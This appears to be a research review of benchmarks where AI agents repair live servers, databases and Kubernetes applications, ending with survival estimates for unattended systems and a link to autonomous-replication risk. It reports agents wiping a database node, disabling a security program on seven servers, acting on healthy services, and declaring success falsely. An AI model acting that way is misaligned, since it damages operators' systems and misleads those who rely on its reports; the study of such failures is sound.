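A single successful check can mislead an agent. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues modified one task so that an outside process reintroduced the database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved because a test write had succeeded before the fault returned. Repeating the check for a minute would probably have revealed that the fault kept returning.

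For the eight models with five reasoning effort levels, going from the lowest to the highest more than doubled the cost per run. The pass rate for repairs rose from 39% to 44%, a gain small enough to be chance.

### Work left over after service returns

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a command-line agent on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks include restoring power to a server, removing a dead database node from its cluster and setting up a storage system. The agents had full administrator rights on containers, virtual machines or physical servers.

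The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, earned 89% of the available credit on average but completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. The list includes large open models but none identified as small. Among the open models, Kimi K3 earned 77%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 61%, and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%. Kimi ran in a different agent program from the DeepSeek models, so its lead may not come from the model alone.

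Gao and colleagues sorted their checks by what each one tested. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The three groups come from different mixes of tasks, and the cleanup checks come from only two tasks, so the 38.9% is weak evidence about cleanup in general.

One of those two tasks reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server had a new identity that didn't match the central registry, so other machines refused its traffic. Many agents restored the connection but left the incident marked as open. Only one of 54 recorded attempts closed it. An open record doesn't harm users, but an unattended system that reads it might start a second repair on a healthy server.

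Some mistakes destroyed data that the repair needed. In one task, recent changes to a small database existed only in a separate log file, and opening the database normally could merge or discard that log before the agent had copied it. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake in at least one attempt. An agent that assumes opening the database is harmless would have no reason to save a copy first, and undoing the step would not restore the log.

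Other agents took destructive shortcuts. After a network fault, one wiped a database node to force it to rejoin its cluster. Another disabled a security program across a seven-server installation because one of the program's profiles was causing trouble. Either repair could have passed a test that checked only whether service had returned.

### Database repairs by people and by agents

Human scores on live repair are rare, but DBA-Bench, a test of database faults by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), includes one. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. If both were tested on the full set, which Fu and colleagues put at 106 cases, the difference is far too large to be chance. Their summary doesn't name the model behind the automated score, so the gap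 can't be attributed to a particular class of model.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DiagDBench*, count 241 cases in DBA-Bench, across PostgreSQL and a second database, TiDB. Their own benchmark has 454 test cases on live PostgreSQL and MySQL databases, but no human score. It measures how well the database performs after the repair:

r = running time after the repair ÷ normal running time

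repair score = 80 − 10 × (r − 1), for r from 1 up to 8

If a set of queries normally takes 2 seconds and takes 3 seconds after the repair, r is 1.5 and the score is 75. A repair that makes the queries faster than normal can score up to 100. The score is zero if the queries fail after the repair or are at least eight times slower than normal. The repair score counts for 70% of the total, and a language model's grade for the written diagnosis counts for the rest.

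In a ReAct harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.2 out of 100. Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 scored between 42.7 and 44.9. A database that works but is slow still earns most of the points, so these scores are not success rates. In more than half of the shortfalls that Zhao and colleagues classified for GPT-6 Astra, the database worked but remained slow.

GPT-6 Astra also ran in two systems designed for database diagnosis, D-Bot and DBAIOps. Each writes a report, and a separate model call then turns the report into a repair script without seeing what the script does. Both systems scored about 20, while the same model scored 56 when it could act, look at the result and try again. The systems differ in other ways too, but this supports the view that repair needs feedback from the live system. A single model call suits the weakest small models in diagnosis, but it doesn't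 get that feedback.

### The missing tests of small models

SREGym and Incident-Arena include no small model, R2Act gives no sizes, and none of InfraBench's models is identified as small. GLM-5.3 Flash, tested in DiagDBench, may be small, but Zhao and colleagues don't give its size. If it has fewer than about 35 billion parameters, its score of 43.0, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would be the best result for a small model in any of these repair tests.

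Only three clearly small models have live repair scores, two from ITBench and one from *AOI*. ITBench's two 8-billion-parameter models repaired the fault in at most 2% of runs, and the system built around Qwen3-14B in *AOI* repaired one of seven faults. All three models are older than Qwen3.5-27B, which matched GPT-5 at diagnosis in one of Cloud-OpsBench's applications, but that result doesn't show whether Qwen3.5-27B could have fixed any of the faults it found.

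SREGym's figures for Stratus suggest that good diagnosis would solve only part of the problem for a weaker model. Without noise, Kimi K2.5 repaired 67.9% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 21.7% of the others. Suppose it had diagnosed 61.5% of faults correctly, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and its repair rates had stayed the same:

0.615 × 67.9% + 0.385 × 21.7% ≈ 50%

Kimi's repair rate would have risen from 40% to about 50%, still far below Sonnet's 78.5%. This estimate is rough, because the additional faults might be harder or easier to repair than those Kimi diagnosed by itself. But most of the gap between the two models seems to come from what they did after diagnosis, and training a small model only to name causes would not reduce that part of the gap.

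## Keeping a system running while faults keep arriving

In most repair tests, the agent starts on a fresh system with one fault to fix and knows that something is wrong, and the test program resets everything afterwards. On an operator's cluster, a second fault can arrive while the agent is still working on the first, and a bad repair stays in place until someone undoes it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a live application for about 90 minutes while roughly sixty faults arrived. Neither of the two models tested, the large open Kimi K2.5 and the low-priced proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna, counts as small.

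### How a run works

Each run uses OnlineBoutique, TrainTicket or Astronomy Shop. Cloud-OpsBench also uses the first two. Astronomy Shop is a demonstration shop with 20 services, and it runs as two copies in separate zones so that one can take over if part of the other fails. Simulated customers send requests throughout each run.

A scheduling program draws faults from a catalogue of 700, in proportions based on a study of one cloud provider's incidents. Some faults directly disturb the running system, for example by cutting off a service. Others arrive as software changes that look sensible and pass the service's own tests. In one such change, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects every item under a dollar. The agent can roll back such a change or write and deploy a correction.

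New faults arrive for an hour, and the rate rises fourfold over that time. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the scheduler removes it. On average, about 6 faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11. After that hour, the run continues for 30 minutes without new faults.

Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes, the test program restarts the agent, gives it all the alerts so far and lets it run for up to 110 seconds. Files in its workspace persist between calls, so it can keep notes. Its 19 tools let it read telemetry and source code, report incidents, restart or scale services, roll back releases, change settings and deploy patches. A checking program blocks forbidden actions, such as reading secrets or deleting the whole test environment.

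The agent also has to work out which alerts come from the same fault. One fault can set off several alerts, and two faults can affect the same service. For 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, more than one active fault could have been the cause.

### The score

Tian and colleagues give each fault credit for up to three stages:

- The agent matches the fault to an incident if its report of that incident contains at least one alert the fault could have caused. Each reported incident can match only one fault.
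- It locates the fault if it names exactly the right service and the right artifact, such as the faulty setting or piece of code.
- It repairs the fault if its action restores health before the scheduler removes the fault, and the system then stays healthy.

A later stage counts only if the agent also passed the earlier ones. The score for a run is

score = 100 × (1 − d ÷ 2) × (matched + located + repaired) ÷ (3 × all faults)

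where d is 1 if the agent attempted any forbidden action and 0 otherwise. Suppose a run has ten faults. The agent matches seven to alerts, locates four of those and repairs none. Its score is 100 × (7 + 4 + 0) ÷ 30, or 36.7. A single attempt at a forbidden action would halve that to 18.3, even if the checking program blocked it.

The score is therefore not a success rate. An agent that located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7, even though customers would still see errors.

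A separate measure, the degradation level, tracks the effect on customers. It is the estimated number of requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, divided by the corresponding number from a run in which no agent acted. If 300 requests failed or were slow with the agent and 240 without it, the degradation level is 125%.

### A runbook in second place

The table shows averages over one run on each application. A degradation level above 100% means customers fared worse than in the run without an agent.

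| Method | Score, Kimi K2.5 | Score, GPT-5.6 Luna | Degradation, Kimi K2.5 | Degradation, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 41.3 | 31.3 | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | 25.6 | 25.9 | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| ReAct | 25.4 | 16.3 | 86.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | 23.5 | 8.2 | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| OpsMem | 19.8 | 21.0 | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| COCA | 19.6 | 28.0 | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Claude Code | 13.4 | 14.3 | 103.1% | 80.7% |
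| Codex | 8.1 | 20.4 | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpenSRE | 3.7 | 8.3 | 99.7% | 92.5% |

The tenth method, a runbook with no language model, scored 33.5, second only to Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5. The runbook opens one incident for each service or other component named in the alerts and looks up the alert type in a fixed table. It rolls back after errors or slow replies, sets the replica count to two when a deployment is unavailable, and restarts pods in most other cases. It reports the cause listed in the table for that alert.

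The runbook also had the highest repair rate, but it repaired only 2.4% of faults, or about four in three runs. No other method repaired more than 2.3% of faults while they were active. Kimi K2.5 had repaired about 40% of faults in SREGym, where it handled one problem at a time. Across all the main runs, only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, and it did so for only three.

The choice between the two models made little difference on average. Across the nine methods that use a model, the mean score was 20.0 with Kimi K2.5 and 19.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Kimi scored at least nine points higher with Keep-agent, ReAct and RAG, while Luna scored eight points higher with COCA and twelve points higher with Codex. The harness mattered far more, since Kimi's scores ranged from 3.7 to 41.3 across methods.

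### What fixed rules contributed

Keep-agent and RAG allow an unusually clean comparison of harnesses. Both use a program to collect telemetry, and the model answers once per call with a diagnosis and a repair plan, using the same prompt and plan format. In RAG, the model also decides which alerts belong together. In Keep-agent, an open-source alert manager called Keep does most of the grouping with fixed rules, mainly by combining alerts that name the same component, and the model can't change its groupings.

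Fixed grouping raised the score by 18 points with Kimi K2.5 and 23 with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Luna, it also raised the share of faults located from 10.5% to 31.3%, perhaps because the model could work on one group of alerts at a time.

Tian and colleagues designed ORBIT to keep an agenda, a list of open incidents and a record of past actions. Its fixed code groups the alerts and publishes the groups before calling the model. The model then located almost no faults and never changed the system, so nearly all of ORBIT's 25 or 26 points came from the code's grouping of alerts. Only three of the 16 other combinations of method and model scored higher.

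Keep-agent also used far fewer tokens than the agents that investigated in a loop. With Kimi K2.5, it used about 685,000 tokens per run, compared with 6.5 million for ReAct. A run has roughly 45 calls, so each call used about 15,000 tokens on average. A small model could process a prompt of that length, but nobody has reported how one scores in this harness.

### More reports, few more actions

As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports but took few additional actions. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per call, while its read requests rose only from 9 to 14. ORBIT's reports rose from 13 to 152 per call. In the last ten minutes, only RAG and Keep-agent still averaged at least one attempted change per call.

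When the agents acted, they often chose the right service. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions in its three runs, and 44 of them targeted a service with an active fault that was never repaired. Its main problem at this stage was choosing the right remedy, as it was for many agents in single-incident repair tests. Keep-agent, by contrast, located 34% of the faults but took no action on them.

No agent attempted a forbidden action, but some acted on services that the incident they cited could not have affected. These out-of-scope actions made up 22% of ReAct's actions with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with about 3% of the runbook's actions. Nearly all of ReAct's actions with Kimi were on services that did have a fault, so in some of the out-of-scope cases it probably confused one incident with another.

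With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left customers worse off than doing nothing, according to the degradation measure. The runbook did too, at 111%. Part of this must be random variation between runs, because ORBIT never acted and still scored 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 acted only five times in three runs and scored 124.3%, while with Luna it scored 77.4% without repairing any faults. Tian and colleagues compared each run with only one recording of the system without an agent, so they can't separate the agent's effect from this variation.

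RAG with Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of harm. Its degradation level was 150.5%, and 47% of its 68 actions targeted a service with no active fault. These needless actions plausibly caused the harm, because restarting or rolling back a healthy service can interrupt customers' requests.

### The same fault, repaired in time and too late

In two of the runs, a release had a bad image tag, the label that identifies which version of a packaged program Kubernetes should run. The correct repair both times was a rollback.

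In OnlineBoutique, the fault hit the checkout service at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, named the service and the artifact, and rolled the release back at minute 65. The health check had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the scheduler would have removed the fault. This was one of the three faults that an agent handled from start to finish.

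In Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also found the right service. It first made two settings changes that didn't help, then tried to edit the deployment, which the checking program blocked. It rolled back at minute 52, but the scheduler removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair could take effect. Recovery in the OnlineBoutique run had taken up to five minutes after the rollback, so two minutes may not have been enough. Claude Code would probably have succeeded if it had started with the rollback.

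The runbook would probably have failed on this fault. It sets two replicas when a deployment is unavailable and restarts the pod when a container can't start, and both actions would reuse the bad image tag. An engineer could cover the case by adding one rule that rolls back a release when Kubernetes reports that it can't fetch the image.

### How far the pace explains the result

Tian and colleagues chose a load of sixty faults an hour, which few operators face, to stress the agents, and they don't claim that it resembles a normal hour in production. The time limits are just as severe. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 typically took 188 seconds to match a fault to an incident, which leaves less than a minute to repair a four-minute fault. Its typical successful repair came 476 seconds after the fault began. If fault durations are spread evenly between four and twelve minutes, about half of the faults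 end sooner than that.

The 110-second limit also favours methods that decide quickly. Writing a patch, building a new image and deploying it can take several minutes, so an agent may have to spread one repair over several calls. A small model on the operator's own GPU could run out of time even sooner. Lee and colleagues' compressed 4-billion-parameter model took 20 seconds to diagnose one prepared incident, so six such diagnoses in a row would take 120 seconds. A faster GPU or running the diagnoses in parallel could reduce the total.

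Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules, in which every fault stayed active until the end of the run.

| Schedule | Runs | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults | 6 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults | 6 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults | 3 | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

The agent repaired half of the faults when there were only five, so its near-zero repair rate in the long runs doesn't mean it lacked the ability. But the short runs also differed in their fault schedules, the time between calls, the version of the test and the machines it ran on. Most importantly, faults in the short runs never disappeared by themselves. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of simultaneous faults from the effect of having less time for each one.

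In the five-fault runs, the agent repaired 15 of 30 faults but located only six, so at least nine repairs came without a diagnosis that met the test's exact standard. Some of those diagnoses may have been correct but worded differently, since Tian and colleagues give no credit for a correct cause whose name isn't on their accepted list. An operator would value all 15 repairs, but the main score counts only the five that followed a correct match and diagnosis.

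Results also vary with which faults are drawn. On Astronomy Shop, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 scored 20.1 on the shared schedule but 7.3 and 17.0 on two others. It repaired at most 5.1% of faults on any of the three schedules, so the low repair rate seems reliable. The ranking is less reliable, because Keep-agent's eight-point lead over the runbook comes from one shared schedule per application and could change with other faults.

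### Learning across 200 incidents

A long-running agent could improve with experience. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, using a system called SDO and 200 consecutive incidents built from SREGym's faults. The test program redeployed the applications for each incident, so only the agent's memory carried over and damage from earlier repairs could not accumulate. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary model.

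After each incident it resolves, SDO writes a playbook with instructions and scripts for recognizing and repairing that kind of fault. It also writes a detector, a short program that checks the cluster for signs of the fault. One detector looks for deployments that refer to a missing ConfigMap. Detectors run continuously without a language model. If a detector fires repeatedly, the system calls the model and gives it the relevant playbook.

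| Memory | Diagnosed and repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| Past incidents, found by text similarity | 59.4% |
| Past incidents, chosen by the model | 31.8% |
| SDO's detectors and playbooks | 65.4% |

SDO's 2.7-point lead over an agent with no memory could easily be chance with 200 incidents. The gain in speed is clearer. In a separate test on 30 new variants of familiar faults, the typical incident took 282 seconds with SDO's memory and 584 without it. The agent with memory solved 18 of the 30, and the one without solved 19.

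The model's success rate fell by half when its memory consisted of raw records of past incidents that it had to search. Li and colleagues found that it tended to settle on the explanation from the first record that looked relevant, even when later evidence pointed to a different one. SDO's detectors also suggested irrelevant playbooks in 9 of 30 unfamiliar incidents, but Sonnet checked the cluster and rejected them. A small model might be easier to mislead, since Qwen3.5-27B did worse with written procedures than without them on one of Cloud-OpsBench's applications.

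Li and colleagues also tested whether an outside check stops an agent from declaring success too early. The task was to deploy 11 applications from source code. An agent working alone declared success every time, but only four applications passed an independent traffic test. All 11 passed when a second agent wrote health checks based on the operator's definition of a healthy system and the first agent had to keep working until those checks passed. The average time rose from 46 to 107 minutes.

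### Agents in production

Two reports describe agents that have run in production for longer than any of these tests, but both rely on their developers' own figures. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) covers several months in a cloud provider's network of routers, switches and firewalls. The system resolved more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes on its own. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these mistakes visibly affected customers. As with the routine incidents that OpsAgent handled at Lenovo, a runbook might have resolved many of these incidents.

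*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that looks after Elasticsearch, a search database. Fixed rules check the system every 30 seconds, and Claude Sonnet 4 investigates every five minutes. Each investigation takes about 150 seconds and 360,000 tokens. A full day at that rate would require 288 investigations and about 104 million tokens, whether or not anything broke. The developers count 300 successful investigations, or only about 25 hours of operation if the agent ran at every interval. SDO avoids most of this token use by calling the model only after a detector fires.

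### A small model on watch

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) included a small model in a test of monitoring, though not of servers. It gave agents 100 tasks on imitation websites, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reached $500. Each task lasted up to ten minutes. In 20 of them, the awaited event never happened, and the agent passed if it never reported one.

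Qwen 3.5 9B, the small model, passed 48% or 49% of the tasks, depending on which waiting tool it had. GPT-5.4, run at a low reasoning setting, passed 68% or 75%. Qwen did best on tasks where nothing happened, passing 95% of them. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because an agent that got stuck and never reported anything would also pass those tasks. On the other 80 tasks, Qwen passed about 37% and GPT-5.4 about 69%.

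When Qwen succeeded, it also reacted more slowly than GPT-5.4, typically after 60 or 124 seconds compared with 42 or 52. Maldaner and colleagues ran Qwen on their own hardware, which generated text more slowly than the commercial service, so the delay is weak evidence about the model itself.

Qwen got the faster of its two results with a tool that watches the page for it. A program compares the page with its earlier state about once a second and calls the model only to judge whether a new change meets the condition. With the other tool, the model chooses how long to sleep and then inspects the page again. The watching program halved Qwen's typical reaction time and cost but left its success rate almost unchanged. For GPT-5.4, the choice of tool made more difference as the wait grew. On tasks of up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 passed 69% with the watching program and 56% with sleep, at typical costs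 of $0.48 and $4.65 per task. Most of the failures with sleep occurred because the model gave up before the event happened.

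## What the results imply for a system running unattended

In SRE-Marathon, a scheduler removed each fault after at most 12 minutes, whether or not an agent had repaired it. On a system with no human operator, a fault that the agent can't repair stays, and the first serious one may end the service. How long such a system would last with only a small model to maintain it depends on how often faults occur, what share clear without the agent, how often the agent repairs the rest, and how often it causes new damage. No benchmark has measured all four for a small model, so any estimate has to assume some of the values.

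### From repair rates to survival

Suppose the agent repairs each serious fault with the same probability p, independently of the others. It then repairs n faults in a row with probability pⁿ. Fault number n is the first one it fails to repair with probability pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p), which gives an average of

first unrepaired fault = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

| p | Basis | First unrepaired fault, on average | Chance of ten repairs in a row |
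|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in ITBench | 1.0 | Practically zero |
| 0.31 | GLM-5.3, a large open model, in Incident-Arena | 1.4 | Under 0.001% |
| 0.59 | GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, in Incident-Arena | 2.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | Assumed | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | Assumed | 100 | 90% |

These figures are illustrative. The measured rates come from faults that researchers chose and injected, and nobody has published p for a small model on a production system.

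Many systems would also fail well before the average. At p = 0.9, the first unrepaired fault is the tenth on average, but slightly more than half of such systems would fail by the seventh. A system needs p = 0.93 for an even chance of repairing ten faults in a row, and 0.993 for a hundred.

Existing tests are too small to confirm rates that high. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 would require an agent to repair about 300 faults without a failure. Incident-Arena has 20 tasks, and repeated attempts at one task reveal little about other faults.

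### How real incidents end

Many incidents end without a difficult repair. In *How to Fight Production Incidents*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, and SRE-Marathon's fault schedule follows the distribution of causes they found. Satarin (2023) gives the full breakdown in a talk of the same title. Code bugs caused 27% of the incidents, failed dependencies 16%, infrastructure 16%, deployment errors 13%, wrong configuration 13%, database or network problems 11%, and authentication failures 5%.

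Two further studies from Microsoft cover services that run language models, whose situation is closer to that of an agent with its own GPU. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) classified severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues classified 156 incidents on one platform between April and June 2025 in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*. The table groups their categories so that the three studies can be compared.

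| What ended the incident | Teams | Generative AI services | Model-serving platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, the problem cleared by itself | 8% | 20% | 48% |
| Restart, extra capacity, rerouted traffic or other infrastructure change | 21% | 12% | 23% |
| Rollback | 22% | 15% | Not listed separately |
| Fix to code or configuration | 21% | 21% | 28% |
| Improvised or outside fix | 28% | 32% | Not listed separately |

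About 79% of incidents in Microsoft Teams ended without a fix to code or configuration. Microsoft's own summary, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues), applies the "nearly 80%" figure only to incidents that began with a code or configuration bug. The figure seems to apply to all incidents, because subtracting code and configuration fixes from the breakdown of all incidents leaves 79%.

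The share of severe incidents that cleared without any change varies widely, perhaps because the teams counted severe incidents differently. Chen, Yan and colleagues excluded false alarms. On the model-serving platform, an engineer still had to confirm each time that no action was needed.

If s is the share of incidents that clear without the agent, the first unrepaired incident comes on average at number

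1 ÷ [(1 − s) × (1 − p)]

Automatic restarts can increase s. Restarts ended another 3% of incidents in the generative AI services and 9% on the model-serving platform, so counting them raises s to about 0.23 and 0.57. For Teams, the breakdown doesn't separate restarts from other infrastructure changes, so 0.08 covers only the incidents that cleared on their own.

| Share clearing without the agent | p = 0.31 | p = 0.59 | p = 0.90 |
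|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (Teams) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 11 |
| 0.23 (generative AI services) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 0.57 (model-serving platform) | 3.4 | 5.7 | 23 |

If we assume the system has one such incident a month, the table also gives its average survival in months. The model-serving platform averaged 52 severe incidents a month, but it serves customers on a scale that no single-GPU system approaches.

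### Damage and missed faults

An agent can also break a system that would have recovered without it. Let h be the chance that its response to an incident causes lasting damage. If the agent responds to every incident, the system comes through one with probability

(1 − h) × [s + (1 − s) × p]

In the most favourable case in the table (s = 0.57, p = 0.9), a damage rate of 5% cuts average survival from 23 incidents to 11. With p = 0.31, the same rate only cuts it from 3.4 to 3.0. Harmful actions therefore matter most for an agent that is otherwise good at repairs, because they become its main cause of failure.

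Waiting to act only on faults that persist recovers part of the loss. The agent can then do no damage in the 57% of incidents that clear without it, and the average rises from 11 to 16. Li and colleagues' SDO uses a short version of this delay and ignores a detector's warning if it disappears at the next check. The 5% figure is an assumption, and some agents could do worse. In SRE-Marathon, one agent took about a third of its actions on services that the incident it cited could not have affected.

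The agent must also notice the fault. On the model-serving platform, automatic checks raised the alarm in 74% of incidents, but in only 54 of the 81 that needed an action, or two thirds. If the checks detect two thirds of faults and the agent repairs 90% of those, it repairs 60% overall. The first unrepaired fault then comes, on average, at number 2.5, instead of number 10 if the checks detected every fault.

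That may be too pessimistic, since an undetected fault can worsen until it sets off another alarm. But customers and engineers found many of the faults that monitoring missed, and an unattended system may have neither. Better monitoring could therefore extend the system's survival as much as a better model would, although more sensitive alarms also give the agent more false reasons to act. In the generative AI services, 11% of the incidents that monitors reported were false alarms.

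### Reasons a small system could last longer

Large online services change constantly, and those changes introduce many of their faults. In Teams, code bugs, deployment errors and wrong configuration caused 53% of severe incidents. Engineers ended 47% of the incidents caused by configuration bugs with a rollback, which suggests that the bad setting was often recent.

A system that nobody updates would avoid many of these incidents. If it avoided all of them and nothing else changed, faults would occur about half as often and the system would last about twice as long.

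Leaving a system unchanged wouldn't prevent every incident, because storage fills up, outside services change their interfaces, and credentials expire. In one of Chen, Yan and colleagues' examples, an alarm went off when more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. The diagnostic report attached to the alarm already contained the cause, an application's expired secret keys. Even a small model could probably read that line, but to repair the fault it would also need permission to issue new keys, which an operator might reasonably withhold.

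Many incidents also leave a service running. About half of the incidents in the generative AI services involved degraded performance, such as slow or failing requests. A system whose users tolerate delays could survive several such faults, so it may keep running long after the first unrepaired fault. The faults would still accumulate, though, and a node that has lost a disk and is short of memory is less able to withstand another.

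An unattended agent may have more time than the hour Incident-Arena allows. On the model-serving platform, which had engineers on call, the typical incident took six to eight hours to resolve. In May 2025, a quarter of incidents took longer than 49 hours. If nobody depends on a quick recovery, a small model could make several attempts or wait for an outside service to return.

Fixed programs can remove some faults altogether, so no language model has to diagnose them. Many requests to the model-serving platform timed out when a long connection stalled. Ranganathan and colleagues introduced an automatic mechanism that kept such connections alive, and one customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. They had no comparison group and describe the link as an association, but such a large drop in the error the mechanism targets is good evidence that it worked.

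A runbook like the one that came second in SRE-Marathon could in principle also include rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. Together with other infrastructure changes, these actions ended 44% of the Teams incidents. That share is an upper limit on what a simple runbook could have ended, because engineers first had to decide which action suited each incident. A system running on one GPU also has no extra capacity to add.

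### Copies that fail together

Running two copies of a system helps less than it seems to. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, both copies fail in the same month with a probability of 1%. If one failure in five comes from a cause that affects both copies, the probability is

0.2 × 0.10 + (0.8 × 0.10)² = 2.6%

About three quarters of that risk comes from the shared cause. Identical copies share their code, much of their configuration and often their credentials. If the same model manages both copies, its mistakes can also affect both. An agent that wrongly identifies a security setting as the cause of an outage could change it on both copies within minutes.

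Rerouting traffic to a healthy copy ended only 3% of severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services and 4% on its model-serving platform. These figures can't measure how much redundancy helps, because a backup that takes over smoothly may prevent an incident from becoming severe enough to count. Satarin notes a similar limitation in the Teams data, because Microsoft's existing tools already prevent many incidents.

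Repeated attempts at a repair, like copies of a model, tend to fail on the same tasks. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 59% chance of passing every task in Incident-Arena, it would pass about 21% of them three times in a row (0.59³). The measured figure is 41%, so some tasks are much easier for it than others.

This limits what a retry can achieve. If attempts were independent, three tries would repair 1 − 0.41³, or 93%, of faults. But both measured figures would also fit an agent that always repairs 40% of faults and has a 32% chance of repairing each of the others on each try. Three tries would then repair 81%. The figures would fit almost as well if the agent could never repair 29% of faults and had an 83% chance of repairing each of the rest on each try, in which case three tries would repair 70%.

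Such differences can also make some systems last much longer than the average repair rate implies. Suppose the agent repairs 90% of faults in half of all systems, where most faults are familiar, and only 28% in the other half. The average repair rate is 59%. If every system had that rate, the first unrepaired fault would come at number 2.4 on average. Instead, it comes at number 10 on average in the first group and 1.4 in the second, for an overall average of 5.7. The repair rate on an operator's own system is therefore more useful to them than a benchmark average.

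### When the agent's own machine fails

In the benchmarks, the agent's model keeps working while the test application breaks. A small model running on the operator's own GPU depends on that GPU, its host computer and the inference engine (the program that loads the model and produces its answers). If any of these stops, the agent stops too and can't investigate why.

The inference engine is a substantial source of failures, accounting for 94 of the 156 severe incidents on the model-serving platform. About 40% of those 94 were timeouts, 29% were resource exhaustion, and 12% were crashes. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the failures to many simultaneous users and widely varying prompt lengths. Only the varying prompt lengths apply to a single agent, but a long investigation can still fill a small GPU's memory.

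Another program can easily detect a crash, and Kubernetes or a similar tool can restart the engine, but wrong answers are harder to catch. Chen, Yan and colleagues describe faulty GPUs that produced gibberish. In 14.5% of severe incidents in the generative AI services, the model returned invalid output or a content filter malfunctioned while the service reported no error. Users often discovered these incidents.

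An agent running on a GPU that corrupts its output would have to use that output to judge whether it was healthy. Complete gibberish would probably do little harm, because the harness would reject it as a malformed request. A fault that only sometimes changes a word or a number is more dangerous, because the resulting command could be valid but wrong.

A program on another machine could catch some of these cases by regularly sending the model a question with a known answer and cutting off the agent's permission to make changes if the reply is wrong. This check would miss errors that occur only with long transcripts or under heavy load, and the second machine can fail too.

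Some hardware faults need a person, because no command can replace a worn-out GPU or a failed power supply. In the generative AI services, hardware failures and other infrastructure maintenance problems caused 18% of severe incidents. On the model-serving platform, bad nodes caused about six of the 156 incidents. Neither share can be converted to a failure rate per server without the number of servers in use. Company policy required Chen, Yan and colleagues to withhold absolute numbers.

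An assumed lifetime still shows when hardware becomes the limit. Suppose a server runs for an average of 36 months before a failure that needs a person, and the agent's repairs would otherwise keep the system going for an average of 23 months. If both kinds of failure occur at constant rates, the combined average is

1 ÷ (1/23 + 1/36) ≈ 14 months

If the agent's repairs would keep the system running for an average of only 2.7 months, the same server reduces that average to 2.5 months. Hardware therefore makes a large difference only if the agent is good at repairs. With two such servers running and nobody to replace the first one that fails, the average time until both have failed is 54 months, only 50% longer than for one. Large services gain much more from redundancy because people replace the broken machines.

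### How far SDO maintains itself

SDO comes closest to a self-maintaining agent because it writes its own playbooks and fault detectors. But it changes only the stored knowledge for the application it operates, and Li and colleagues keep the model and the interface for detectors constant. The tests didn't include faults in SDO's own controller or in the service that runs its model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

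A human operator still defines what counts as a healthy application and can call the agent when all the detectors miss a fault. SDO then writes a new detector for that fault. Without an operator, nobody would report missed faults, so SDO would not write detectors for them, and any gaps in the definition of health would remain.

SDO can deploy an application from source code, so when running unattended it could in principle rebuild a damaged system instead of repairing it. Test deployments used an average of 21.9 million tokens each. A rebuild could remove many faults without an exact diagnosis, but it would not restore lost data and would reproduce any fault already in the source code.

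The results are weak evidence about small models. Anyone can inspect, edit or undo SDO's stored knowledge, so an operator could have a stronger model write the playbooks and detectors and then leave a small model to use them. Li and colleagues didn't test this. If SDO's memory speeds up a small model's repairs without making more of them succeed, as it did with Sonnet, it would shorten outages but hardly change how long the system runs before a fault goes unrepaired.

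### What assessments of autonomous replication add

Some AI safety researchers study the related question of whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without anyone's permission. Maintenance is part of that problem because a copy that stops at its first serious fault is less of a threat than one that runs for years.

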